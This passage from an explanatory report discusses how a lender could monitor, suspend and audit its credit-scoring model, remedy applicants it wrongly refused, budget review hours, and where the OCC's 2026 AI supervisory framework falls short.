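Before it sees any bad results, Larkfield should decide what would make it stop using the model, because afterwards it will be easy to find reasons to delay. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that, before deployment, a bank may record which circumstances call for human review or suspension.

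Suppose Larkfield reviews 60 random decisions a month and sets the threshold at six wrong ones. If 3% of all decisions are wrong, the sample will reach the threshold by chance in fewer than one month in 100. If 15% are wrong, it will do so in nine months out of ten. A threshold of two would catch smaller problems but would raise an alarm in more than half of months with a 3% error rate.

The power to suspend the model shouldn't belong to a manager whose bonus depends on the number of loans. It should also be easier to stop the model than to restart it. An analyst on duty could be allowed to halt automatic refusals for two days, while a restart would require the head of risk to confirm that staff had found the cause and that a fresh sample was sound. A partial suspension is often enough. In the website case, Larkfield could have sent only the website's applications to loan officers.

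Suspension is realistic only if something can replace the model. Larkfield refuses about 300 people a month, so handling those cases by hand at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours a month, or about five hours per working day. A hospital that switches off a sepsis alert may need extra ward rounds. Tolomia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that US examiners already ask about "kill switches" in routine examinations. A bank also needs to rehearse what it will do after using one.

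Besides the inputs, scores and versions that monitoring requires, Larkfield needs to keep the reasons it sent, the source of each fact, every threshold with the date it was set, and every decision to suspend or restart. If it buys its model, its contract should require the vendor to give advance notice of changes. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) says that vendors can alter a language model's behaviour with an update, which is one reason a single validation may be insufficient.

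A lender can also use these records to find the people it has already harmed. The OCC's framework covers remedies after a "misfire". According to Legal 500's summary, the bank may identify everyone affected, assess each person's harm, and have someone independent verify that the work is complete. If a faulty data feed had misreported incomes for two months, Larkfield could re-score all 600 refusals from that period with the correct figures. If 40 of those applicants should have been approved, Larkfield would write to them without waiting for complaints.

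The lender could offer each wrongly refused applicant the original loan and compensation for what the refusal cost them. Someone who borrowed €1,500 elsewhere for a year at 30% interest instead of 12%, and repaid it in one sum, paid €270 too much. People whom the model wrongly approved may need help too. The lender might refund late fees for website borrowers who got loans they couldn't afford, and spread their payments over a longer period.

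Remedies are much harder when the fault is a disparity. In a month like the trial month, Larkfield would refuse 105 good borrowers in group B, 60 more than if the group's false positive rate had matched group A's. Nobody can identify those 60 among the 180 people refused in group B because of selective labels: Larkfield never observes whether the people it refuses would have repaid. It could invite all 180 to apply again under a corrected model. If it paid them all compensation, it would pay many people it had rightly refused, but almost nobody would qualify if it required proof that they would have repaid.

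### Dividing 120 hours of review

Suppose Larkfield can afford 120 hours of review a month. Its own staff cost €40 an hour and an outside auditor costs €100. It might divide the hours like this:

| Task | Hours | Cost | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare income and bureau entries with original documents for all 300 refusals, at six minutes each | 30 | €1,200 | Wrong entries |
| Review 60 random decisions blind, at 20 minutes each | 20 | €800 | Errors nobody anticipated |
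| Prepare and score planted files | 10 | €400 | Careless review |
| Maintain and read the monitoring charts | 15 | €600 | New applicants, broken data |
| Change the stated reasons and re-score | 5 | €200 | False explanations |
| Outside audit, 240 hours a year | 20 | €2,000 | Proxy, wrong target, understated risk |
| Reserve for investigations and remedies | 20 | €800 | Whatever the other tasks find |
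| Total | 120 | €6,000 | |

The total cost is 8% of the €75,000 that Larkfield earns on a month's loans. Approving a random sample of refused applicants in the lower-risk band would cost another €2,500, but the auditor needs that sample to estimate how many good borrowers the model refuses.

If Larkfield spent all 120 hours reading refusals, it would have no time left to look for the other four faults. Managers might still prefer this, because each error they find affects a person they can identify. Suppose 15 of the 300 refusals rest on a wrong entry and the six-minute check finds 12 of them. That takes 30 hours, or 2.5 hours per person helped. With all 120 hours, staff could spend 24 minutes on each file and might find 14, so helping the two extra people would take 45 hours each.

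The reserve is the easiest item to cut but probably the worst one, because without it Larkfield would pay for alarms that nobody had time to investigate. The website investigation alone would have used about seven weeks of the reserve.

### What the OCC's framework leaves to banks

The OCC's framework is not binding. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks and the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it. It also wouldn't cover a conventional formula like Larkfield's. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that the framework is aimed at generative and agentic systems, and that earlier guidance (SR 26-2) covers traditional models.

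Examiners also now have less power to press for improvements. A "matter requiring attention" is a formal demand that a bank fix something. Under standards that took effect on 2 November 2026, examiners can issue one only for an actual violation of law or an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. According to Crowell & Moring, the possibility of a future violation isn't enough by itself. An examiner who finds that a bank has never tested whether its stated reasons are accurate, but can't show that any notice was wrong, may therefore have no grounds for a formal finding, although CFPB examiners told car lenders to start testing in much the same situation. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop such limits because of the risks from AI.

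Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework later that month. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objected that models can reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and that the OCC leaves banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. It also accused the OCC of omitting the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for risk, and of being inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

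The OCC says that using AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, and that banks should manage AI's risks within the categories they already use. Better Markets slightly overstates its case about boards. Morrison Foerster's summary lists a governance component under which the board and senior management "may establish an SI risk appetite" and name accountable executives, though "may" makes this optional. This component is also hard to reconcile with the OCC's instruction that banks shouldn't have to define a separate risk appetite for these systems, so the complaint about inconsistency has some basis.

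The criticism on fair lending is stronger. Banks must still give refused applicants accurate reasons, but the change to Regulation B removed the federal effects test from their obligations. In 2022 the OCC expected banks to monitor AI outcomes for violations of consumer protection law, including fair lending, according to Mayer Brown's *Supervisory Expectations For Artificial Intelligence Outlined By US OCC* (2022). But since January 2026, its examiners no longer have to carry out regular fair-lending risk assessments at community banks (Mondaq's *OCC Announces Guidance Reducing Compliance Scope For Community Banks*).

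The OCC describes that change as tailoring examinations to each bank, with more attention to material financial risks (ABA Banking Journal, *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks*, 2025). But when a model rejects good borrowers in group B, the bank loses only potential profit, so an examiner who looks mainly for threats to the bank's finances has little reason to investigate.

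Better Markets wants both a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI and independent audits of lending models. The explanations would help an applicant whose income a clerk had mistyped, but audits would be needed to find a gap like the one between groups A and B.
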